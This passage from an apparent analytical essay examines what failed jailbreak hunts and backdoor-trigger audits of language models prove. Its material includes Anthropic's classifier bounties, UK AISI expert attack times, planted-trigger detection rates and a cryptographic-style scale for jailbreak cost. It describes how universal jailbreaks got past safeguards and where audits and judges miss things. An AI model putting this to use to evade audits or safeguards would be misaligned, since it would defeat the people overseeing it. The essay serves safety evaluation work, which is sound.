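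However, the expert's own 500 variants also failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If expert skill helped as much there as on the weaker models, this failure would be stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of the 1,000 random variants, because an expert success rate of 3.6% (12 times 0.3%) would almost certainly have produced a success in 500 tries. But one person chose all 500, so they are not a random sample of what experts might try, and the ratios come from models whose safeguards failed often. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so its results don't bound the success rate of an attacker who uses them.

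### When the judge misses successes

FAR.AI used three automatic evaluators and counted a response as a success only if it met all three standards. To check the evaluators, its staff labelled 600 responses by hand. After a second look at the disagreements, they concluded that the evaluators missed 58 of 246 real successes, or 23.6%, and wrongly counted 8 of 354 failures as successes, or 2.3%.

Such a judge makes a strong jailbreak look weaker. If a jailbreak really works on 90% of requests, the expected measured rate is

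0.9 × (1 − 0.236) + 0.1 × 0.023 ≈ 69%,

which is below the 75% bar. With independent errors, the jailbreak would still pass the final stage by luck about one time in six. To have an expected reading of 75%, it would need to work on about 98% of requests.

If the search would recognise only one in six such jailbreaks, its 1,000 draws provide about as much evidence as 165 draws from a search that recognises them all. The upper limit on these jailbreaks' share then rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%. An attacker can use the jailbreaks the judge misses, so at that limit an attacker should expect to try about 55 variants to find one, down from 334.

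In biology, the evaluators missed a third of real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every biological request would therefore score 67% on average and would usually fail the test for universality. No random variant was counted as universal in biology against any of the four models, and the evaluators' errors could explain some of that apparent resistance. They can't explain all of it, because the same evaluators recognised ten universal biology jailbreaks in the expert tests of Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The errors probably depend on the style of the response, so they lower some jailbreaks' scores much more than others'.

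FAR.AI could measure the miss rate only on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so it remains unknown for the models where an empty result matters most. Its staff also checked 100 responses from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, the predecessors of models that later produced no finds, and ultimately counted no real successes in either set. They had first labelled five GPT-5.5 responses as successes, all of which the evaluators had missed, but reversed all five labels on a second look. The reversals may well be right. However, the staff rechecked only cases where they and the evaluators disagreed, so the review could raise the evaluators' apparent accuracy but not lower it.

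FAR.AI acknowledges that it probably missed some jailbreaks and argues that this doesn't change the ranking of the models. That seems right, given the size of the gaps between the models. The argument is less reassuring for a bound based on zero successes, because a single missed jailbreak would raise the count to one.

### The probability that a trigger remains

The team in the invented audit has a different problem, because it wants to know whether the model has a trigger and cares little about the share of prompts that work. The detection probability from the planted triggers is useful for this problem.

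Let q be the probability, judged before the search, that the model has a trigger, and let d be the probability that the search would find it. An empty search can come about in two ways. The model may have a trigger that the team missed, with probability q(1 − d), or it may have no trigger, with probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trigger remains as

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)] = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

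If d is 0, the result is simply q, and the search has changed nothing. If d is 1, the result is 0.

Suppose the team starts with q = 10%, an invented figure. With the measured d of 60%, an empty search lowers the probability of a remaining trigger to 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%. Across the interval for d, from 31% to 83%, that probability falls from 7.1% to 1.9%. For this reduction, the team spent $8,100 on the search and fifteen times as much on testing it.

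The starting probability q matters at least as much as d. The same empty search lowers a q of 1% to 0.4% and a q of 50% to 29%, so two readers can agree on everything the team did and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. A report should give d and let readers supply their own q, or show the result for several values of q.

Past audits can suggest a prior probability that a model has a trigger. Laplace's rule of succession treats all possible rates of triggers as equally likely at the start. Under this rule, after n models without a trigger, the probability that the next model has one is 1/(n + 2), or 10% after eight clean models. But auditors usually know only that earlier searches found nothing. If those searches would have missed four triggers in ten, some of the eight models may have had one.

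The formula also assumes that a search of a clean model always comes back empty. If searchers raise false alarms with probability a, the term 1 − q becomes (1 − q)(1 − a). At 43%, the highest rate compatible with the test on clean models, the remaining probability would be 7.2% instead of 4.3%, because clean models would produce empty results less often.

An empty search also changes where to look next, according to search theory, which the US Navy developed in the Second World War to hunt submarines. Suppose the team divides its 10% in the same proportions as the planted triggers: 4% for a trigger based on meaning, 3% for a fixed phrase and 3% for a combination of conditions. The specialists found all four planted triggers of the first kind and one in three of each of the other kinds. Taken literally, these rates leave nothing for triggers based on meaning and about 2.1% for each of the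 other two kinds. Four finds out of four don't prove a perfect detection rate, but most of the remaining risk probably lies with phrases and combinations. Another 40 hours of the same search would spend much of the effort on the kind that is already least likely, so the specialists would do better to look for phrases in the weights.

### Ten times the effort

The test on planted triggers stopped at 40 hours, so it doesn't show how much the probability would fall if the same specialists searched for 400. That depends on how quickly they would keep finding triggers after the fortieth hour.

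One assumption is that the discovery rate, λ, is constant, so the chance of missing a trigger for t hours is exp(−λt). If a 40-hour search has a 0.4 chance of missing the trigger, λ is about 0.023 per hour, and the chance of missing it for 400 hours is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. If q, the probability before the search that the model has a trigger, is 10%, then the probability that it has one after 400 hours of finding nothing is about 0.001%.

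But triggers differ in difficulty, so the average rate falls as the specialists find the easy ones first. When the rates for individual triggers follow an exponential distribution, the chance of missing a randomly chosen trigger for t hours is

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b).

With b = 26.7 hours, this also equals 0.4 at 40 hours. At 400 hours it is still about 0.063, and the probability that a trigger remains is 0.7%, almost 600 times what it is under the constant rate.

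The specialists' method may also be unable to find some triggers at all. Suppose it can never find 35% of them and finds the rest at a constant rate, again chosen so that 40% remain unfound at 40 hours. Searching for longer could then lower the unfound share by at most five percentage points.

| Assumption | After 40 hours | After 80 hours | After 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discovery rate | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
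| Slowly falling rate | 4.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 35% of triggers out of reach | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The table gives the probability that a trigger remains. All three assumptions give the same probability at 40 hours because the test fixes the value there. The probabilities differ by a factor of about two at 80 hours and by a factor of more than 3,000 at 400 hours.

The test results don't help to choose between the three assumptions, because the likelihood of the six discovery times and four misses differs by less than 20% between the best and the worst. If a developer reported 0.001% after 400 hours, that figure would come from their choice of curve.

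Before telling the specialists their results, the team could have let them continue for another 40 hours on the four models where they had missed the trigger. The team would have expected them to find 2.4 more triggers under the constant rate, 1.5 under the falling rate, and 0.5 if about a third of all triggers could never be found. With only four models, the result would rarely have shown which assumption was right, and the extra hours would have cost another $32,400. The cautious course is to make no claim about searches much longer than those in the test.

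Discovery rates can also rise after a slow start. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes two runs of an automated system that develops its own jailbreak strategies. Together the runs took about 15 hours and cost $116. In one, successful attacks accumulated at a nearly steady pace. The other had a long exploration phase before its most productive strategies began to work. A team that stopped this slower run early would have found little and might have wrongly extrapolated a low discovery rate.

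### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software and watches for crashes. As fuzzing spread, practitioners began to ask what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop. Böhme (2018) called for statistical methods to answer these questions in *Assurance in Software Testing*.

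One way to get a bound comes from ecology. If biologists keep catching new species, their survey is far from complete, while a long run of familiar species suggests that few remain to be found. *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing by treating different behaviours of a program, such as the paths that inputs take through its code, as species. It defines residual risk as the probability that the next input will reveal a new species. If a crash would count as a new species, the probability that the next input reveals a first crash can't be greater than the residual risk.

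The Good-Turing estimator, which the framework includes, calculates this probability from the species that have appeared exactly once:

U ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of such species and n is the number of inputs. To see why it works, imagine that any one of the n inputs had come last. It would have revealed a new species only if no other input had produced the same one. The share of inputs for which this is true is f₁/n.

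In one campaign in *STADS*, a cruder estimate of the chance that an input would find a new path was about 2 × 10^−8 after 100 hours. This estimate was based on how many inputs it had taken to find the latest path. At an illustrative 1,000 inputs per second, the fuzzer would still find a new path about every 14 hours on average. So even when the risk per input is tiny, there can be a good chance of a discovery within the next day.

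The specialists in search B could try something similar by sorting the 2 million replies into types. Suppose they found 40 types that occurred only once (an invented figure, like the rest of the audit). The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt would produce a new type is then 40 in 2 million, or one in 50,000. This estimate covers any new behaviour that the sorting would register, including behaviour nobody had thought to look for. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 670,000 on the chance of a switch of language, but it covers only switches that the team's language detector can recognise.

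The difficulty is sorting a language model's replies into types. A fuzzer can record the path an input takes through the code, but replies have no obvious equivalent. If every difference in wording counts as a new type, almost every reply is new and the estimate approaches 1. If the only types are "English" and "not English", the estimate is zero after an empty search, and a subtle change in the model's advice would never show up. A team that wants to use the method should fix the types in advance and check that its planted triggers would have produced new ones.

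Adaptive search also violates an assumption behind both the Good-Turing estimator and the rule of three, that all the inputs come from one fixed distribution. Many fuzzers, and the program in search B, build new inputs from earlier ones that produced something interesting. Each discovery changes what the program will try next and can lead it to a group of behaviours that it couldn't reach before. The earlier inputs no longer represent the next one, so the estimate may be much too low just after such a discovery.

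The specialists could avoid this by freezing the program after its last adaptation, drawing, say, 200,000 new prompts from it at random, and counting only those. If none produced a switch of language, the rule of three would put the share of prompts that do so below 0.0015% with 95% confidence, provided the detector missed nothing. This bound is ten times weaker than the one they would get by counting all 2 million prompts, but they could defend it for prompts generated by the frozen program.

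## What bounties and expert red teaming have shown

The rule of three doesn't apply when people use their judgement to hunt for jailbreaks, but readers can still judge such a search by what later searchers found. The fullest public record concerns the Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic has tested and rebuilt several times since 2024. These separate models monitor a chatbot's prompts and replies and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

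### The first bounty

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who report faults. Anthropic ran one on an early version of the classifiers through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. About 800 people applied. Anthropic had a language model score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 applicants, most with some experience of jailbreaks. Participants received ten harmful questions and a description of the system's design, and tried to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten in detail.

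The pass threshold was again half the score of a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after hearing which answers had passed. The reward rose with the number of passes, up to $15,000 per report. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, no report passed on all ten questions. Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

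The paper counts 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Its headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is the cautious end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers divided the usage logs into time slots and counted every slot in which a participant sent a query. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. The paper acknowledges that people may overstate their own hours, in which case the estimate would be too high.

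The researchers excluded 28 of the 113 reports, mostly because they were not applicable or covered the wrong subject. Nine of the remaining 85 passed on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report passed on more than five. Participants earned their reward at half that detail and had no financial reason to seek more, which weakens the second result.

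The result also depended on the choice of questions. Only four reports passed the hardest question, compared with over 30 for the easiest. If the two or three hardest questions had been left out, the same attacks might have counted as a universal jailbreak.

One report did seem to answer every question. The researchers traced it to an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens through after a classifier had flagged the reply, and they didn't count it because the classifiers had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker could have used the error just as well. However, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the scoring method, and the researchers judged that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of the answers were.

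The biggest qualification is that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which few customers would accept. The paper also describes a practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The abstract mentions both results, but the 3,000 hours people spent on attacks were against the prototype. The evidence for the practical version came from automated tests, in which 4.4% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers.

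### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a model guarded by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, so anyone reporting the results at that point could truthfully have said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four participants did so over the next two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

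Two days after the challenge began, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

Anthropic's estimate of 3,700 hours covers only the 339 participants who passed at least one question. Anthropic reports that 13,960 people tried the demonstration in all and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. It applied the filter to see how the system held up against people with jailbreaking experience, which is reasonable because the others spent less than half an hour each on average. But the estimate is not directly comparable with the first bounty's total, because the first bounty selected participants by their activity rather than their success.

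In two ways, the demonstration was easier to attack than a real product. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of updating them in response to attacks.

The universal jailbreak does not prove that the second system was weaker than the first. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time (exp(−4,720/3,700)). Even after thousands of hours, finding one jailbreak is only slightly different evidence from finding none.

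A year later, Anthropic wrote in a summary of these events that people had found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme. This combines the bounty, in which nobody found one, with the demonstration, which had different questions, rules and participants.

### Four more systems

The next bounty was invitation-only, offered rewards of up to $25,000, and tested classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It ended in May 2025, and the participants moved on to Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later published red-teaming results for four successive systems, the first of which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the table, a serious vulnerability ("high-risk" in the paper) is an attack that passes on more than five of eight questions at half the detail.

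| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange: one filter reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage: a cheap filter passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production: the first stage reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

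The last-generation system used the same basic design that had survived the first bounty. The finders of its four universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The universal jailbreak against the exchange system took 100 hours.

The two-stage system provides the most direct check on how much can be concluded when a bounty finds nothing. Participants sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate about what its participants could find with the effort they made, but anyone who took it as evidence that no universal jailbreak existed would have been wrong.

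The production system, from January 2026, has the best record of the four and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Its red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours but sent only 198,000 queries, the fewest of the four. If the system had been as weak as the last generation, which had four universal jailbreaks per 695,000 queries, their search would still have found none about 32% of the time. If it had been only as strong as the two-stage system, which experts broke, the search would have found at most one serious vulnerability about 48% of the time. These calculations assume that queries are independent and that the earlier rates are exact. More realistic assumptions would probably make the comparison even less certain.

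The paper also notes that the first serious vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than in any of the other three systems. But it was the only one found, whereas the figure for the last generation is the shortest of 13 discovery times, which would tend to be lower even if every vulnerability were equally hard to find. The researchers recognise that this measure depends on how much red teaming was done, and they rely mainly on the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

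The rules also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, cut the rewards for less universal attacks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their scoring criteria. It estimated 1,736 hours of work using fixed five-minute slots. This may be too low, because a participant who thought for 20 minutes between two queries would get credit for only about ten minutes. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the first bounty's 4,720 hours, where the survey determined the slot length.

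In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack, developed over months of research, that succeeded against the Constitutional Classifiers where almost all human effort had failed. A total of human red-teaming hours therefore needs a separate figure for automated search, such as OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6.

### Expert time

UK AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. By then, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

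The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is real progress, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak, but had to develop a new one for the second, which took seven hours. The ratio of the two times is also very uncertain. If each is a single discovery time and the chance of success per minute is constant for each system, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

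Differences within a single period are nearly as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A developer could therefore appear to make a 30-fold improvement by reporting a different category of request. Results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed that the gap between companies remained in July 2026.

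A 2026 newspaper report, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, says the same red team later needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Another 40-fold rise would have put the time at about 280 hours. The result shows that nobody should extrapolate from the earlier pair of figures, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped, because hacking is a different category from biological misuse and the team's own methods have improved.

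UK AISI's seven hours is far less than the thousands of hours that produced one jailbreak or none in bounties, largely because the figures count different things. A bounty's total includes the time of everyone who failed, while UK AISI reports the time of a team that succeeded. If participants sent the 695,000 queries to the last-generation classifiers at the same pace as queries to the production system, they spent about 6,100 hours in total, or roughly 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak, but the people who found the jailbreaks reported only 27. The larger figure is more relevant to a developer who expects attackers like the average participant, and the smaller to one who expects talented attackers.

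UK AISI's unbroken run of successes is a reason to expect a jailbreak in a new system even after a search finds none. Suppose a reader starts with a 95% probability that the system has a universal jailbreak. If a search that had a 60% chance of detecting one finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 88%. An empty search is much more useful as evidence of how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak than of whether one exists.

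### What an unclaimed reward can show

In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. If someone claims a reward for doing so, their cost was probably lower than the reward, but if the reward stays open and unclaimed, the cost to break may be higher.

The second inference needs more assumptions than the first. A searcher works for the reward only if

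p · s · R > c,

where R is the reward, p is the chance of finding a jailbreak, s is the chance that the sponsor accepts it and pays in full, and c is the cost of the search. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals information about biological threats. Take a specialist who charges $200 an hour, with invented values of 20% for p and 80% for s. The expected payment is $5,600, which covers 28 hours. An unclaimed reward of $35,000 might therefore mean only that such specialists saw no good prospect of success within 28 hours.

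Participants don't always calculate this way. On the mean estimate of hours, the first bounty paid about $20 an hour, far less than an experienced specialist could charge elsewhere. Many people presumably took part out of curiosity or for the experience, so the bounty drew more effort than the money alone would have bought. Each universal jailbreak against the last-generation system took 27 hours, which would cost $5,400 at $200 an hour, well below the top reward. Rewards can therefore understate or overstate the cost to break.

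The inference also fails if the people who could find a jailbreak don't take part. Participants in Anthropic's programme must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They cannot publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A researcher whose career depends on publications may prefer to work outside the programme, and a criminal is unlikely to apply.

Someone who finds a jailbreak may not report it, because a buyer might pay more than Anthropic or because the finder wants to keep using it. Anthropic sets payments on a sliding scale at its sole discretion, so finders who don't trust its judgment may not bother to report. Others may delay reporting to work out more detail, since more detailed results earn more. The jailbreak must be new, which discourages delay because another participant could report it first.

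A further problem with a bounty for a hidden trigger is that the model may not have one. In the invented audit, the model has a 10% chance of having a trigger and search B has a 60% chance of detecting it, so a specialist who repeats search B would have about a 6% chance of finding something. Even if the sponsor is sure to pay, a reward of $35,000 is worth about $2,100 to the specialist, while the search costs $8,100. The reward would have to exceed $135,000 for the specialist to expect a profit. A smaller reward could stay unclaimed for years and provide almost no evidence about the model. The sponsor would do better to pay for the search itself, or to include models with planted triggers and pay for those finds as well.

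### The case against contests

In the 1990s, companies often offered a prize for breaking their encryption products and then advertised that nobody had won it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticized the practice in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998). He argued that the rules were usually unfair, since contestants often lacked information a real attacker would have, and that nobody knew who had tried to win or how hard they had worked. He also argued that the prizes were too small to attract experts. He calculated that $10,000 would pay for two weeks of a competent analyst's time at $125 an hour, which wasn't enough for a serious attempt, and the analyst might still earn nothing.

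He compared such a contest to a prize for burgling his house. If nobody claims the prize, it might mean that no capable burglar heard of the offer, or that one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal.

A standing, well-paid programme avoids some of the problems of a short contest. Participants in Anthropic's programme get free access to its latest protected model, and in the bounties for the two newest systems they also saw sample questions and scoring criteria, so their conditions are arguably more favourable than a real attacker's. Usage logs give at least a rough measure of how hard people tried. The programme can reward every new universal jailbreak, not just the first, and a specialist can spend months building tools and knowledge that will be useful again. In a one-week contest, most of that work would be wasted. All the full successes in the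 demonstration came on its last two days, which suggests how much a programme can miss by closing early.

But the system tested in a standing programme changes over time. Anthropic keeps the model and classifiers in its programme up to date, so hours spent testing last year's version can't simply be added to hours spent on this year's. This is a reason to give claims based on such testing an expiry date. With a short contest on an unchanged system, it is at least clear which version was tested.

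Schneier's objection about who took part has also held up better than the others. The bounty on the two-stage system had high rewards, generous rules and more than half a million queries, yet participants still missed what outside experts found. UK AISI says it also found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, when it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks. Bounties are worth running for the faults they uncover, but a bounty that finds nothing should count as weaker evidence of a system's strength than a search that finds nothing by a team that has recently broken similar systems.

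### How to report the hours

A total is more informative when the report also gives the number of active people and the rule for counting them. The first bounty could be reported as having 405 participants or 183, and the demonstration as having 13,960 or 339. Even a sensible rule can exclude skilled people. In the first bounty, someone skilled enough to be blocked fewer than three times would not have counted as active. For the later systems, Anthropic left out queries from anyone whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to exclude people who used the free access for other purposes. The rule also needs to cover teams, since a team of two found the universal jailbreak in the demonstration.

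The spread of effort matters at least as much. In the first bounty, 183 people spent 4,720 hours, an average of 26 hours each. Everyone could have worked for about 26 hours, or ten people could have worked for 300 hours each and the other 173 for about ten. In later bounties, finders reported an average of 27 hours for four universal jailbreaks and 100 hours for another. If everyone in the first bounty had stopped at 26 hours, most would have given up before the point at which finders typically succeeded. A report should therefore state how many people reached, say, 30 and 100 hours.

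The participants' level of skill should appear alongside those figures. Applicants to the first bounty described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters, and a developer with that information can report each group's hours separately. It is just as relevant how many attempts came from people and how many from programs. The 198,000 attempts on the production system average one every 32 seconds of estimated working time, which suggests that scripts sent many of them.

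Total hours overstate how much testers covered when many of them tried the same things. If each of 183 people spent their first five hours (an invented figure) on the same published jailbreaks, those 915 hours would cover no more than one person could in five. A developer can estimate the overlap by grouping similar attempts in the logs, and report the number of distinct approaches along with the hours.

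Partial successes show how close the searchers came, so published results should include the number of passes for each submitted report and each question, not only the number of universal jailbreaks. These counts don't show whether a near miss is dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simple model in which an attacker needs detailed answers to a series of independent steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the rate of the best participant. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because a real attacker could retry a step, combine several jailbreaks or find the missing part elsewhere.

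A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards can also be less useful to an attacker than it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker using either one would have received many wrong answers, and someone without training might not have noticed. The researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities, so a report should include the quality of the answers as well as the number of attempts that got past the safeguards.

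## What cryptographic security levels add

Effort totals from bounties are hard to compare because they depend on who took part and how the sponsor counted the hours. Cryptographers compare very different systems by security level, the base-2 logarithm of the work the best known attack needs. For a cipher with 128-bit security, that attack takes about 2^128 steps. Some AI researchers want a similar measure for language models. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for instance, base their computation counts on the work factor, the traditional term in computer security for the effort needed to breach a system.

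### From key search to bits

A cipher scrambles messages under a secret key, and an attacker who knows the cipher can always try every key. If the key has k bits, there are 2^k possible keys. After t different tries, the attacker has found the right one with probability

ε = t/2^k.

The work divided by the probability of success, t/ε, is therefore 2^k whether the attacker stops early or late. For k = 128, that is about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would take about 11 trillion years to try every key. Their chance of success in the first year would be about one in 11 trillion.

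Other attacks may be cheaper, so the security level is a minimum:

level = min log₂(T/ε),

where the minimum runs over all known attacks, T is an attack's work and ε is its probability of success. The length of the key sets only an upper limit. For AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, an attack from 2011 lowers the level to about 126. For RSA, an older method whose security depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers, the gap is enormous. In slides for NIST, the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, Regenscheid (2026) rates RSA with 3,072-bit keys at 128 bits.

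Theorists used to ask mainly whether an attack's running time grows polynomially with the length of the key, which tells a user little about a key of one particular length. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, the full version of a 1997 paper, instead bound an attacker's success for stated resources. In one of their tests, the attacker submits pairs of messages. The system encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right one, and the attacker has to work out which. The advantage of attacker A is

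Adv(A) = P(A answers "right" | right) − P(A answers "right" | left),

which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always knows. The scheme's concrete security is the largest advantage that any attacker can get with running time t, q queries and μ bits of encrypted text. Bellare and colleagues count these resources separately because real encrypted messages are usually harder to get than computing time.

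They apply this to CBC, a common way to encrypt long messages in blocks. Even with an ideal cipher, an attacker who sees n blocks of b bits may have an advantage of up to about n²/2^b. With 64-bit blocks, this limit is 1 in 17 million after 8 megabytes but reaches 1 after 34 gigabytes, regardless of key length.

An effort-relative claim also lists resources and an outcome, but only for one searcher. A concrete security bound covers every possible searcher with those resources, including those with ideas nobody has had yet. No experiment can establish that, so the proofs assume that the underlying cipher is sound. The only support for this assumption is that cryptanalysts have tried to break the cipher and failed.

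Micciancio and Walter (2018) made the bit scale precise in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*. A system has k-bit security if it is as hard to break as an ideal one that forces the attacker to search through all k-bit keys. When the attacker has to find something, such as a key, the level is log₂(T/ε), as above. When the attacker only has to tell two cases apart, it takes about 1/δ² repetitions to distinguish a small advantage δ from luck, so the level for an attacker who always answers is log₂(T/δ²). An attack that takes 2^40 steps and gains an advantage of 2^−20 then implies a level of 80 bits, not 60. Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* proposes another definition for both kinds of task, so the exact meaning of a bit is still under discussion.

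Auditing, like cryptography, involves both search and decision tasks. Recovering a trigger is a search, while deciding whether a model has one means telling two cases apart. A detector that is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and it would take tests on thousands of models to show that it beats chance.

### Strengths with expiry dates

NIST attaches dates to its security levels. According to *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, a website that tabulates official advice, 112 bits, the level of RSA with 2,048-bit keys, is acceptable until 2030, and 80 bits is acceptable only for old data.

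NIST sorts new cryptographic methods into five categories of resistance to quantum attack instead of rating them in bits. Each category has a reference problem, such as finding an AES-128 key for the lowest and an AES-256 key for the highest. A method belongs to a category if breaking it takes at least as much work as solving the reference problem, so NIST doesn't have to predict how fast future quantum computers will be. Auditors could similarly report which planted triggers a search reliably finds, which readers can interpret more easily than a number of operations.

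NIST finalised its timetable on 27 October 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that after 2030 the agency will deprecate public-key methods that a quantum computer could break, so users may keep them at their own risk. It will disallow them after 2035. Federal agencies must move their most sensitive systems earlier, by the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. NIST believes that its approved symmetric methods, such as AES, already meet at least the lowest category if they offer 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

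These dates reflect policy as well as mathematics. NIST had expected to disallow 112-bit public-key methods from the start of 2031. In a draft timetable (copy kept by NAESB, an energy industry standards board), it proposed only to deprecate them then, because organisations also have to move to quantum-resistant methods. Barker and Barker (2025) have since replaced the time limits in NIST's draft key-management guide with a reference to a separate document, so NIST can change a deadline without revising its estimate of a method's strength.

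### Why people trust these levels

A security level describes the best known attack, so it has the same logical weakness as a report that 40 hours of searching found nothing. Five things make a security level more credible, and searches for hidden triggers mostly lack them.

Cryptographers agree on what counts as a break. Someone who claims to have found an AES key can prove it by decrypting a new message. Judgements about whether a jailbreak succeeded are less reliable. FAR.AI found that its evaluators missed almost a quarter of real successes. A searcher who doesn't know what behaviour a hidden trigger causes may see that behaviour and not recognise it.

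Cryptographers also publish their algorithms so that anyone can attack them. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key. Developers of commercial models usually keep the weights and filters secret. Publishing the weights helps, but less than publishing a cipher does, because nobody wrote down the rules the model follows and researchers can't yet read most of them from the weights.

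Ciphers also have a long record of attempted attacks. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes AES, designed in 1998, as having "barely a scratch". Two other well-known designs, the RC4 cipher of 1987 and the SHA-1 hash function of 1995, have been broken. Cryptanalysts also attack weakened versions of a cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling, which shows how close they are to breaking the full version. Anthropic reported progress of this kind against AES in July 2026. Developers replace a language model long before anyone could study it for 20 years. The closest equivalent to a weakened cipher is a set of planted triggers of increasing difficulty, and few audits include one.

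Cipher designers leave a wide margin. Going from 112 to 128 bits of security multiplies an attacker's work by 65,536. UK AISI's specialists took about 40 times as long to break the later of two AI systems as the earlier one, an improvement of about 5.3 bits.

Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. Someone who plants a trigger phrase has a similar advantage. With the vocabulary of Khilar's small model, each token in the phrase adds about 15.6 bits to the work of guessing it, so a four-token phrase takes 62.3 bits. But an auditor can do better than guessing the whole phrase. Khilar's method found part of the phrase in the weights, and if an auditor knows one of the four tokens, only 47 to 49 bits of guessing remain, depending on whether that token's position is known. The length of a trigger phrase, like the length of a key,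 therefore sets only an upper limit on the work of finding it.

### Jailbreak costs in bits

The costs that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured are easy to convert. Against Tulu3-8B after preference training (DPO), the cheapest of three jailbreak attacks needed 40.9 TFLOPs to succeed on half of the harmful requests, and

log₂(40.9 × 10^12) ≈ 45.2.

The table gives the same conversion for all three attacks, before and after the developers trained the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The last column uses the unrounded values.

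| Attack | Base model | After DPO | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based | 43.1 | 45.2 | 2.2 |
| Refinement | 43.3 | 46.2 | 2.8 |
| Gradient-based | 45.8 | 48.9 | 3.1 |
| Level (the minimum) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 2.2 |

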